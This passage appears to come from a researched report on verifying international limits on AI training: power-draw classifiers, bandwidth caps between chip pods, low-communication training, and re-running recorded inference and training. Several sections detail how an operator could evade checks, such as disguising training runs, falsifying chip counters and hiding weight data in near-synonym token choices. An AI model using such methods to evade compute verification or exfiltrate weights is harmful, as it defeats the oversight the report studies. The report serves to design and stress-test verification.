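Evidence for whole data centres is weaker, since Kimpson and colleagues had to simulate the power readings. When the operator made no attempt to hide, their method detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large training run. The method needs only a modest meter, one that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. However, the researchers had to invent their own model of inference power and have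 not checked it against a real facility.

### When the operator disguises the work

All four of these 2026 studies included tests against an operator trying to deceive. Rahman and Tajdari ran the most extensive tests, with 20 families of disguise over five rounds. After each round they retrained the classifier on the new disguises and tested it on ones it had not seen. At the start, a classifier trained only on ordinary work caught 6–96% of the disguised training, depending on the disguise. In the last round the evader knew how the classifier worked, and the best disguise escaped detection 94% of the time. Retraining fixed this for known disguises, but the classifier still caught only 43–87% of unfamiliar ones from that round. Training spread across several chips was much easier to catch, with at least 99.6% detected.

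Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, and their improved classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth, which mixes a light form of fine-tuning into a lot of ordinary inference, only 48–88% of the time. They raised this to at least 98% by also checking for the dip in power during the optimizer update. But they designed this check for that disguise, and a verifier may not know about a new disguise before someone uses it.

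In the data-centre simulation, only one of eight strategies was a serious problem for the verifier. It varied the amount of work in each training step so much that the rhythm disappeared. The strongest version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but a test that combined a day's recordings still caught 87% of runs. In small-scale training, this version needed 93% more compute to reach the same result.

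Kimpson and colleagues conclude that hiding a training run takes much more compute, but that may not deter a state if the limit on training is low. With 93% more compute, the 2.9-day run of 10^24 FLOP on 10,000 H100s would take 5.6 days. Of the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp measured, the one that slowed training most cut its speed by 69%, which would stretch the run to a little over nine days. The added time matters more for a run that already takes months.

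An operator may also be able to falsify the readings. The built-in counters that Rahman and Tajdari used report through software that the operator controls, so the operator could send invented numbers or replay the record of a permitted job. Their results therefore assume secure chips that prevent this. Readings from the verifier's own meter are harder to falsify, but the operator still controls the work and the equipment between the meter and the chips. A large enough battery could smooth out the swings in power, and a data centre might have a legitimate reason to install one, because those swings strain the electricity grid. The verifier could then measure power between the battery and the chips. Even so, power use and network traffic are weak evidence on their own, because the operator has so much control over them.

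### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose a verifier classifies 10,000 job-days (one job running for one day), of which 10 are illicit, and the classifier is right 99% of the time on both legitimate and illicit job-days. On average, it will correctly flag 9.9 illicit job-days and wrongly flag 99.9 of the 9,990 legitimate ones, so only about 9% of its alarms will be true.

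The table repeats the calculation with error rates from the studies, treating them as if they applied to job-days.

| Classifier | Illicit job-days caught, of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 99% of the time | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| Rahman and Tajdari, whole collection | 9.9 | 306 | 3% |
| Rahman and Tajdari, hardest unfamiliar disguise | 4.3 | 306 | 1.4% |
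| Kimpson and colleagues, one simulated day, strongest disguise | 8.7 | 15 | 37% |

Rahman and Tajdari report that about 97% of the runs their classifier labelled as training were training. The share was that high because 62% of all their runs were training. If only one run in a thousand were a violation, the same error rates would make 97% of the alarms false.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more training. Watching for longer works better, as the last row shows, and a verifier needs to catch a long run only once. If the ten illicit job-days belonged to a single run, even a classifier that caught 43% of them would flag at least one with 99.6% probability if its misses were independent. But a disguise that works one day will tend to work the next, so the misses are likely to be correlated. In the simulation, 25 of 200 disguised runs were hidden so well that the test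 would not have caught them however long the monitoring lasted.

False alarms can persist in the same way. Bulk inference jobs and some non-AI programs may repeat in a regular cycle that resembles training. Kimpson and colleagues also found that an Nvidia A100's power-management system produces its own slow rhythm when the load varies. A verifier could keep a list of harmless patterns for each facility, but an operator who knew the list could try to make training match one of them.

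### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning combines training, which updates the weights, with inference, which doesn't. The model writes many attempted answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the optimizer changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference and may take most of the computing time. A developer can write answers and update weights on separate chips, and most of the chips in the run would then look as if they were serving users.

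If 90% of the computation in a run of 10^23 FLOP goes into generating text, a perfect classifier would label only 10^22 FLOP as training, a tenth of the true total. Under the draft agreement, a run of 10^23 FLOP is at the limit for post-training, while a run of 10^22 FLOP barely needs approval.

Reinforcement learning scatters small updates through a lot of inference. This pattern is much like the disguise that Rahman and Tajdari, and Gargiulo and Kulp, found hardest to detect, although developers doing reinforcement learning produce it without meaning to deceive anyone. The three studies on real chips concentrated on ordinary training and fine-tuning, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well a classifier would handle this pattern.

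Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that generating data might come to dominate the cost of training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise warns that regulation may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between training and inference. Training would still leave some signs, because the chips that generate the data need updated weights from time to time, and ordinary serving rarely requires such large transfers. A verifier could look for those transfers, or physically cap the bandwidth so that they take too long.

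### Using alarms to direct closer checks

Defenders of workload classification can reply that it doesn't have to prove anything. Baker and colleagues treat it as a supplement, too coarse to verify compliance on its own. Kimpson compares an alarm from a classifier to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which prompts an investigation. In the example above, inspectors would investigate about 110 job-days instead of 10,000 and still find nearly all the illicit ones.

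This argument is convincing for careless violators but less so for a state that has prepared a disguise. If the disguise always works, all ten illicit job-days are among the roughly 9,900 that raise no alarm. Inspectors who also checked 90 of those at random would have about a 9% chance of finding an illicit one. A 95% chance would take about 2,600 random checks, which would undo much of the reduction in inspections.

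Closer checks also make the power readings more informative. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much hidden computation could fit within a known amount of energy. That depends on the energy each operation takes, which varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings. Using measurements on A100s, the paper calculates that total energy alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. In the most favourable case, where the verifier could re-run the declared work under known operating conditions, the bound fell to 5.9%.

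For 10,000 H100s over 90 days, 5.9% of peak capacity would still be about 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than four times the draft's limit on training. The same amount of hidden work would be much less worrying under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because it would be less than a twentieth of the limit.

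## Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips

Hidden computation is less dangerous if the chips doing it can't combine their work into one model. An operator could show that they can't by dividing its data centre into pods, which are groups of chips with fast links to one another and only slow links to everything else. The slow links can easily carry users' text, but the updates that chips exchange in ordinary training would take far too long to send. Inspectors would need to examine the cables and network equipment, but not the code, data or models.

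When several pods train a model together in the ordinary way, each works on different data, and after every step they share their proposed changes to all the model's parameters (weights). For a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, one such update is 200 GB. Sending it at 100 megabits per second (Mb/s), in the range of a home internet connection, takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The step itself might take ten seconds, so the link would slow training by a factor of about 1,600. The same link could carry about thirty times the text output of a pod that generates 100,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, which needs only 3.2 Mb/s at four bytes per token.

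### A pod of 128 chips

The original proposal was to manufacture chips in fixed sets that could communicate quickly only with one another. Scher and Thiergart adapted it to chips already in use by putting the limit in the network equipment. Their example uses pods of 128 H100s. Meta did most of the training of Llama 3.1 405B in groups of this size, and a pod is large enough to run such a model efficiently. A physical switch on each pod's outside connection sets the bandwidth to either about 400 gigabits per second or 1 megabit per second. A camera or a visiting inspector can see which position the switch is in.

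The 1 Mb/s cap is based on the traffic of ordinary training, which is over 1,000 Gb/s for each pod. It allows for a cheater who exchanges updates a hundred times less often and compresses each one a hundredfold, which would reduce the traffic to about 105 Mb/s. The cap would slow even that training run by a factor of 100, but it is slightly above the 0.7 Mb/s that the pod needs for text.

A cheater could also use pipeline parallelism, which splits one very large model across the pods so that each pod holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a 1 Mb/s link carries the results for only 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the results a hundredfold raises the rate to 1,250 tokens per second, which is still about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training of Llama.

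This works only if the pod has no other way to communicate. Inspectors would have to trace every cable that leaves it, including the separate network that technicians use to manage the servers. They would also return at random times, keep cameras on the connections, and monitor the supply of approved equipment so that nobody could substitute a fast cable that looks like a slow one. Scher and Thiergart also suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal screen that blocks radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could send 500 Mb/s. Disks are just as much of a problem, because a technician who carried a 200 GB update from one pod to another every hour would move data at the equivalent of 440 Mb/s.

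In a project that Scher supervised, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, 2026) tried the idea on two machines with two Nvidia A100s each. Training an 8-billion-parameter model produced 16–24 Gb/s of traffic between the machines, while answering text requests averaged about 0.08 Mb/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a hard cap of 8 Mb/s.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype shows that the traffic differs, but not that an inspector could rely on the readings. The monitor was software on the operator's own machines, so the operator could easily falsify its readings. It also took a reading only every 15 seconds, so it could miss short bursts, although a second alarm would sound once traffic passed 2 GB in an hour. A limit built into the network equipment avoids both problems, provided that inspectors trust the equipment. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point to a parallel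 prototype by Amodo, which uses a separate network processor to limit each tray of chips.

### Training with fewer exchanges

The main objection to bandwidth caps is that developers can train models with much less communication. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then average their changes and continue from the shared result. If they average every 100 steps instead of every step, they send a hundredth as much data. They can send even less by sharing only the largest changes, rounded to a few bits, and saving the rest for a later exchange.

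*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combined the two techniques to train a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet. Up to 20 participants contributed at once, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and anyone with the hardware could join or leave. Participants exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them by a factor of 146. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. The figure was 82% for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that another group trained over the internet in 2024, even though its sites exchanged updates less often.

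The loss of quality was small enough to be hard to measure. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had nearly twice as much training data. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against Llama 2's 84.3%. The two models learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of slow links. Llama 2 also dates from 2023 and is far weaker than the best models of 2026. But volunteers trained Covenant-72B over the internet using about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is already half of the draft agreement's limit on training.

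Lidin and colleagues report link speeds of 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads. Their compression settings imply that each participant sent about 2 GB per round, which would take more than two minutes at 110 Mb/s, so some links may have been faster. At 1 Mb/s, the upload alone would have taken 4.4 hours for every 20 minutes of computing.

Google has tested a newer version between its own data centres. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2–5 Gb/s, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have. In a simulation of eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gb/s instead of 198 Gb/s. Models trained with it averaged 64.1% on a set of tests, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. According to the team's paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*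 (2026), sites don't have to wait for one another, so training continues if one drops out, and sites can use different generations of chip. A violator could therefore keep training after an inspection shut down one site, or add old chips that nobody had registered.

Pipeline parallelism has improved as well. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the ratio of communication to computation fell as models grew. In *Agora* (2026), contributors connected over the internet each ran one stage of a model, and communication typically took less time than computation. Other work, such as *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), loosens the requirement that all sites have the same weights after each exchange.

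The table shows how much these methods would weaken a cap for the 100-billion-parameter model, assuming that each step takes ten seconds and that the chips can keep computing while data is in transit.

| How the pods exchange updates | Slowdown at 100 Mb/s | At 10 Mb/s | At 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full, after every step | 1,600 times | 16,000 times | 160,000 times |
| In full, every 100 steps | 16 times | 160 times | 1,600 times |
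| Compressed 100-fold, every 100 steps | None | 1.6 times | 16 times |
| Compressed 100-fold, every 500 steps | None | None | 3 times |

A cap of 100 Mb/s is useless against the better methods, and a cap of 10 Mb/s is nearly useless. Even 1 Mb/s slows the run by much less than the factor of 100 that Scher and Thiergart aimed for, because their example was a model four times as large, with shorter steps. The last row is speculative because none of these runs combined such long gaps between exchanges with such heavy compression. Scher and Thiergart also cite a test on a small model in which exchanging every 500 steps gave clearly worse results than exchanging every 125.

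Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested DiLoCo with 500 steps between exchanges. It cut the total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each exchange still caused a spike of more than 1 Gb/s, which easily set off their alarm. However, they neither compressed the updates nor spread them out over time. A cheater who did both would probably have stayed under the cap, because an update to the 8-billion-parameter model, compressed a hundredfold, would be 0.16 GB and take less than three minutes to send at 8 Mb/s.

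### What one pod can do alone

Capping a pod's outside links does not affect training that stays inside the pod. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s reach 10^23 FLOP in 23 days and 10^24 in about seven and a half months. With 8-bit numbers and the same utilisation, those times halve to about 11 days and just under four months. Limiting pods to this size would therefore do little to enforce the draft's limit on post-training, and would only delay a violation of the main limit.

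The delay is still useful. A facility with 10,000 H100s has 78 such pods and could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 2.9 days if they all trained one model together. A cap that prevented joint training would stretch the run to seven and a half months, the time one pod needs alone. A cap that slowed joint training by a factor of 16 would stretch it to about 46 days, and a factor of three to only about nine days. These figures ignore the efficiency lost when many copies of a model train separately, which would help the verifier by lengthening the run.

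Newer chips make each pod more powerful, as shown by a 2026 training run at Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model that uses 23 billion of its parameters for any given token, with pretraining due to finish on 1 December. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese press report, the run needed 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP and about three months on 11 racks of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At that pace, one rack would reach 10^23 FLOP in five weeks and 10^24 in a year. It could probably go twice as fast, since the project seems to have used less than 20% of the chips' peak speed. A rack of 72 GB200s has the peak speed of about 164 H100s, so an agreement would have to define pods by computing capacity rather than number of chips.

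A cap would also do little to restrict reinforcement learning, because most of the computation goes into writing answers. Dozens of pods could write the answers and send them as text to a single pod that updates the weights. The cap would significantly slow only the return of the new weights, which takes 18.5 days for 200 GB at 1 Mb/s. But developers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on (a method called LoRA). An add-on a thousandth of the size of the model would take 27 minutes to send. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list both methods as gaps they have not yet tested.

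A bandwidth cap can stop ordinary training across many pods by making it take decades. It also slows low-communication training, by an amount that depends on the model and will shrink as methods improve. It does not affect work inside a pod or the exchange of text.

### The burden on ordinary work

The most immediate difficulty is loading a model. At 1 Mb/s, Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days to reach a pod's memory. Scher and Thiergart would therefore let the operator turn the switch to high speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s the model loads in 16 seconds, but pods could exchange a complete training update in that time. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending the weights first to a server that the verifier trusts, which would check them before passing them on. The equipment could also speed up only the inward link and keep the outward one slow, because loading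 only needs inward traffic, while pods that were training together would have to send data out.

Smaller pods would make training harder, but they would also restrict which models an operator could serve. Eight H100s would need about ten years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but their 640 GB of memory could not hold the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which take up about 810 GB at two bytes per weight. A model too large for one pod would have to pass intermediate results over the slow link, and would then run too slowly to be useful. Pods of 128 chips avoid this problem for most models but allow more training in each pod. Some verifiers might welcome the restriction, since Scher and Thiergart note that very small pods could also enforce a ban on running the largest models.

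Even plain text may exceed the 2024 cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that current hardware can process up to about 10,000 tokens per second per chip when running DeepSeek-R1. At two bytes per token, a rack of 72 chips would need about 11.5 Mb/s, and a cap that allowed this would hardly slow the best low-communication training methods. Scher and Thiergart expect that operators could compress the text a great deal, but inspectors could not then easily tell it from other data.

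Long inputs would mostly cause delays. A million-token document, at four bytes per token, would take 32 seconds to arrive at 1 Mb/s, even with no other users sending data. Operators also like to save a model's intermediate results for long conversations so that the model doesn't have to process the earlier text again. Those results are much larger than the text, so the operator would have to keep them inside the pod, and a user who returned later would need to reach the same pod.

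Images are harder to fit under a cap than text. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests on a four-chip cluster, producing one image every two seconds caused peaks of 5.6 Mb/s, which is below their own cap but well above Scher and Thiergart's. If traffic grew in proportion to the number of chips, a pod of 128 would peak at around 180 Mb/s, and a cap high enough to allow that would no longer stop low-communication training. Short videos caused less traffic because the chips took so long to make each one, though faster models would increase it. Scher and Thiergart suggest confining images and video to certain pods under closer inspection. Another option is to cap only the data leaving a pod, so that a model could receive images but answer only in text.

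The cap would also affect researchers, because much of the computing at AI companies goes to experiments rather than full training runs or serving customers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test such experiments or non-AI work such as weather simulation. An operator would probably want some uncapped pods for this work, which inspectors would have to check in other ways.

The equipment itself should be fairly cheap, and operators can change the cap without replacing any chips. The parties could therefore easily raise the cap if they later agreed to allow larger training runs, but a state leaving the agreement could also restore its full capacity by changing the switch settings back.

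### Small clusters joined over the internet

Bandwidth caps work only where inspectors can see the cables. The draft agreement lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility, so a violator could hide many clusters of this size and connect them over the internet. The draft forbids this, but enforcing the ban would require finding the clusters and proving that they are working together.

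*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates the cost of such a network. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft. The study uses a simulator based on published experiments and assumes that each site stays within the 16-chip limit, has a 100 Mb/s connection, and can run for about two years.

| Size of the run | Sites | Cost of hardware | Compute for an equally good model in one cluster |
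|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The first row is the most troubling for the draft because two legal-sized clusters in different buildings would be enough to break its main limit. But one such cluster using 8-bit numbers could do the same in about two and a half years, so distributed training contributes less to this than it seems. The violator could finish sooner by adding sites. Scaling Rahman's figures suggests that eight or nine sites, costing around $8 million, could do it in six months.

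Larger runs quickly become inefficient. Each site can hold only a fairly small model, so the violator ends up training it on far more data than is ideal, and averaging the work of hundreds of copies wastes more computation. A single cluster could match the model from a distributed run of 10^26 FLOP with about a fifth of the computation. Rahman's figures for these runs are also much less certain, because the simulator's main settings come from experiments with at most 16 copies of models no larger than 16 billion parameters, and the biggest simulated networks have up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B did better than the simulator originally predicted, so the estimates may understate what a violator could achieve.

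Slower links between sites greatly increase the cost of the hardware a violator needs. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, Rahman calculates that the hardware costs $13 million with 1 Gb/s links, $31 million at 100 Mb/s and $2.8 billion at 10 Mb/s, where the violator would need 3,082 sites. But Rahman advises against capping internet connections. The average American connection already downloads at 310 Mb/s and uploads at 57 Mb/s, there are too many customers to audit, and a violator who can buy the chips can afford a faster connection. Monitoring traffic is no more promising, because each site would need less than 40 Mb/s of encrypted data and could disguise its pattern. The same cost estimates are a good argument for caps inside monitored facilities, where the verifier knows which links to slow down.

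Rahman's main change to the draft is a limit on memory. The draft measures clusters by their computing speed, which favours older chips with a lot of memory. Fifty A100s count as just under 16 H100s, but they have 4,000 GB of memory, compared with 1,280 GB for 16 H100s, so they can train a much larger model. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced a new definition that also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB. According to Rahman, this cuts the largest model that a hidden site can train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A violator would need about five times as many sites to reach the same quality, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly 50% more. The earlier announcement had said the cost would nearly double. Ordinary workstations and eight-chip servers stay well below the limit.

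The memory limit makes no difference at 10^24 FLOP, however, because the cheapest network for that run already uses two clusters of 16 H100s, each with exactly 1,280 GB of memory. Two sites need only a handful of people. MIRI argues in its announcement that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, with so many technicians that one of them would surely report it, but this may be true only of a frontier-scale run. To find two sites, a verifier would have to know where the chips went when they were sold. Rahman recommends a chip registry with location checks, short-notice inspections and rewards for whistleblowers, but expects whistleblowing to be of little use against a state.

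## Recording the work and re-running samples of it

Power readings and bandwidth caps narrow down what a facility's chips could have done, but they can't confirm the operator's account of the work. To check that account, a verifier can rerun part of the declared work and compare the results. The main obstacle is secrecy, because the work involves valuable models, private data and customers' conversations. The operator would therefore keep the full record, give the verifier cryptographic commitments to it, and later open a few randomly chosen parts on computers that both sides guard.

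### One check from start to finish

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, follows one chatbot request through such a check. The request reaches a pod over a cable with a network tap, which copies the passing data. The tap turns each group of data packets into a hash, a short string that changes completely if even one character of the input changes. Nobody can work back from the hash to the input. The verifier receives only the hashes, which serve as commitments because the original data will no longer match them if the operator later alters it.

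The operator needs protection too, because a rival's device is attached to its cables. A glass splitter sends the stream of hashes to both sides. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap sent nothing else. The tap adds no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message, so each side records when the hashes arrive.

The operator keeps the data and writes an index of which hashes belong to which piece of work. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to a trusted cluster. This is a small group of computers with no connection to any outside network. The operator supplies the original data, and the cluster confirms that it matches the hashes. The cluster then reruns the request with the declared model and settings and compares the new result with the recorded one. It can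 also check whether the agreement permits the model and the use. The cluster sends out only a short verdict.

Afterwards the operator will want proof that the cluster kept no data. The draft describes a test for monitored pods that could also work here. The tester fills the entire memory with random data that can't be compressed, then requests randomly chosen pieces of it. A machine that had secretly kept other data would not have room for all the random data, so it would return wrong data or respond too late. On a pod, the test takes tens of minutes for working memory and hours for disks.

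### Shavit's scheme

Much of this procedure comes from Shavit's 2023 proposal, in which the chip itself records training through the memory snapshots described earlier. For each snapshot, the chip hashes the weights in its memory and stores the hash. It takes snapshots at random times, because an operator who knew when one was coming could swap in harmless weights just before it. Shavit's examples assume that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average.

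A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot holds only a slice of it. But even a slice contains millions or billions of numbers, and a different training run would almost certainly produce different ones. For every run, the operator keeps a training transcript, which contains the code and settings, the data in the order it was used, and full copies of the model saved at regular intervals ("checkpoints"). If inspectors find a snapshot on a chip, the operator has to provide a transcript of the run that produced it.

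Inspectors would visit the chip or have it brought to a neutral site, then check its serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit estimated that if the world had ten million chips, catching a run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days, with 90% probability, would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Catching runs at the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP would take roughly ten times as many.

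The scheme works only if the operator can't replace the chip's software with a version that keeps no record. Later designs avoid this requirement by recording the work from outside the chip.

### Where to put the taps

Taps between individual chips would capture the most data, but those links carry terabytes per second, and manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware to add the taps. Baker and colleagues consider taps between servers more practical. Links between servers carry around 100 GB per second, which would still fill a one-terabyte disk every ten seconds, so a tap could keep only a random sample.

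The 2026 draft moves the tap further out, to the link between a pod and the outside world, which carries much less data. The data is also easier to interpret because it includes the text of requests and answers. The design suits inference better than training, because a training run inside one pod would send little through the tap except data going in and a model coming out. To follow training step by step, the verifier would also need to tap or sample the fast links.

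Even the slow link carries more than text, including technicians' logins, file transfers and scheduling messages between programs. Any unexplained traffic could hide something. The draft's cost estimate assumes that the total is at most a hundred times the text traffic, but this assumption isn't based on knowledge of what real data centres send.

Baker and colleagues also combine recomputation with power meters and compute accounting, because re-running honest records can't reveal work that the operator left out.

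### Why honest results differ

Running the same model on the same input can give slightly different results, because chips round numbers and the result depends on the order in which they add them. Suppose a chip kept only four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 plus 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

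The order depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many requests the chip processes at once. Some models also send each token to one of several specialised parts, and the choice of part can depend on other users' requests. The differences are tiny, but occasionally they change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model given the same prompt 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness switched off, produced 80 different answers.

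One remedy is to remove the differences. Baker and colleagues suggest whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of additions doesn't matter. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that the operator record the chip type, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and the number of requests in each batch. Its author used such information to reproduce the calculations of Qwen3 4B, a small open model, bit for bit. The program is a proof of concept and is not yet optimised for speed.

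A critic of the draft objected that every library and custom program in a data centre would have to stay reproducible, and that any update could break this. The author replied that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The critic accepted this for inference but not for training. That distinction seems fair because training involves many more programs and each step depends on the ones before it.

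### Setting a tolerance

The other remedy is to accept small differences and measure how large they are. Karvonen and colleagues do this for inference. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total:

total = model's score + temperature × random number

Temperature is a setting that controls how varied the answers are. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that the operator records, so the verifier can generate the same ones. The verifier then feeds the whole recorded answer into the model and calculates the totals at every position at once. This keeps the two texts from drifting apart, and it processes three to five times as many tokens per second as writing the answer did. For each token, the verifier calculates:

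gap = highest total − total of the recorded token

If the recorded token is the one the verifier would have picked, the gap is zero. Suppose the verifier's totals are 7.31 for "mat", 7.30 for "rug" and 2.10 for "moon". Rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.01 for a recorded "rug", but not the gap of 5.21 for a recorded "moon". In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

To set the tolerance, the verifier first runs the declared model on hardware it trusts, using every combination of chips and software that the parties accept as honest. It averages the gaps over batches of tokens and sets the tolerance so that, for example, only 1% of honest batches exceed it. Including more types of hardware reduces false alarms but widens the tolerance, which leaves more room to cheat.

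### Experiments on inference

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using 2,000 prompts and about a million output tokens for each configuration. They changed one setting at a time and measured how well the gaps separated altered runs from honest ones at false-alarm rates up to 1%. When the model's weights were rounded to 4 bits, they could reliably detect the change within 300 tokens, less than a page of text. This matters to a verifier because a rounded model can serve the same users with less computing, which frees chip-hours for something else. Detecting a model in which only the stored intermediate results were rounded, to 8 bits, was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

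The method failed in two cases, both with the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, when the honest samples came from two types of chip. It couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a fault that made the software choose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. Using the same hardware and software as the operator solved the first problem, and giving more weight to rare large gaps solved both. One common inference program differed from the others by about as much as the 8-bit rounding did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the honest samples. A treaty would have to settle in advance how to treat such programs, because an operator using that one would fail the check every time, however many tokens the verifier examined.

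A 1% false-alarm rate is workable if the errors are random, because the verifier can test more tokens from the same job before accusing anyone. Simpler tests are easier to fool. One, which doesn't need the seed, measures how improbable the recorded text is under the model. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted an altered model's temperature so that its average score matched the original model's, this test did little better than chance.

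In a faster method, the operator records a compressed sample of the model's internal calculations. In tests, this detected 4-bit rounding from only two tokens. However, it can't show that the model wrote the text, because an operator could invent an answer, pass it through the right model and record valid calculations.

### Hidden data in ordinary answers

Checking answers token by token also helps detect data hidden in ordinary-looking text, which bandwidth caps don't prevent. An operator could hide data by, for example, choosing between near-synonyms according to a code. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies this as a way to steal a model's weights, but pods secretly training together could send their updates the same way.

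A position in the output can carry a message only if the verifier would accept more than one token there, and two acceptable tokens allow one bit. Rinberg and colleagues found that rounding leaves more than one acceptable token at about one position in fifty. With two at each of those positions, the average is 0.02 bits per token. Without checks, a token from a vocabulary of 131,000 could carry 17 bits.

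The paper tests four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts and adds up the most information that any encoding scheme could hide in text the verifier would accept. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this was less than 0.5% of what unchecked text could carry. At that rate, a thief who could otherwise smuggle out a one-terabyte model in a day would need more than 200 days. The abstract puts the false-alarm rate below 1%, while the list of contributions gives 0.01%.

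For a pod of 128 H100s sending 0.7 megabits of text per second, 0.5% of that traffic is about 3.5 kilobits per second. At that rate, the 100-billion-parameter model from the previous section would need 53 days to send one update, even after hundredfold compression, compared with 4.4 hours at the full 1 Mb/s. Combining the two methods could close most of the gap that low-communication training opens. This assumes the verifier can check everything leaving the pod, including images and technicians' traffic, but the experiments covered only text.

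A single suspicious token doesn't prove cheating, because about 0.1% of honest tokens from the largest model received the worst possible rating. At that rate, an honest pod generating 100,000 tokens per second would produce about 100 such tokens every second. The verifier therefore has to combine ratings over many tokens, without knowing whether a cheater has concentrated the message in one user's answers or spread it across thousands of users' answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses this problem with statistical tests that stay valid no matter how often the verifier checks the accumulating data.

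### Re-running a piece of training

For training, the cluster starts from one checkpoint in the transcript, applies the recorded data in the recorded order, and sees whether it arrives at the next. Rounding errors build up here too, so Shavit accepts the segment if:

distance between recorded and recomputed weights < ε

The tolerance ε depends on the hardware's rounding noise and must be wider for segments with more steps. If a chip stored a snapshot of a slice of the weights during the segment, the recomputed weights must also match that slice.

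Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier re-runs only a random sample of segments. Re-running 93 segments, the sample size in the earlier example, takes 9.3% of the original computation if the run has 1,000 segments and 0.93% if it has 10,000. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, 100 H100s at 40% utilisation could finish that 0.93% in about three days.

Shorter segments mean more checkpoints, and each can take up terabytes. Storing ten thousand one-terabyte checkpoints would cost about $450,000 at the price Baker and colleagues quote for solid-state drives. That is about a third of the roughly $1.4 million it would cost to rent the chips for the run at $2 per chip-hour, though the operator can reuse the drives once the verifier has finished. Storing the text from inference is far cheaper, at around 0.01% of the cost of producing it.

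### What a match does not prove

A matching segment shows that the recorded data and code lead from one checkpoint to the next, but not that the operator's chips followed that path. Baker and colleagues therefore also require that nobody could feasibly have produced the record without doing the declared work. No one has yet proved that any method guarantees this for training, and the known defences are tests for known tricks.

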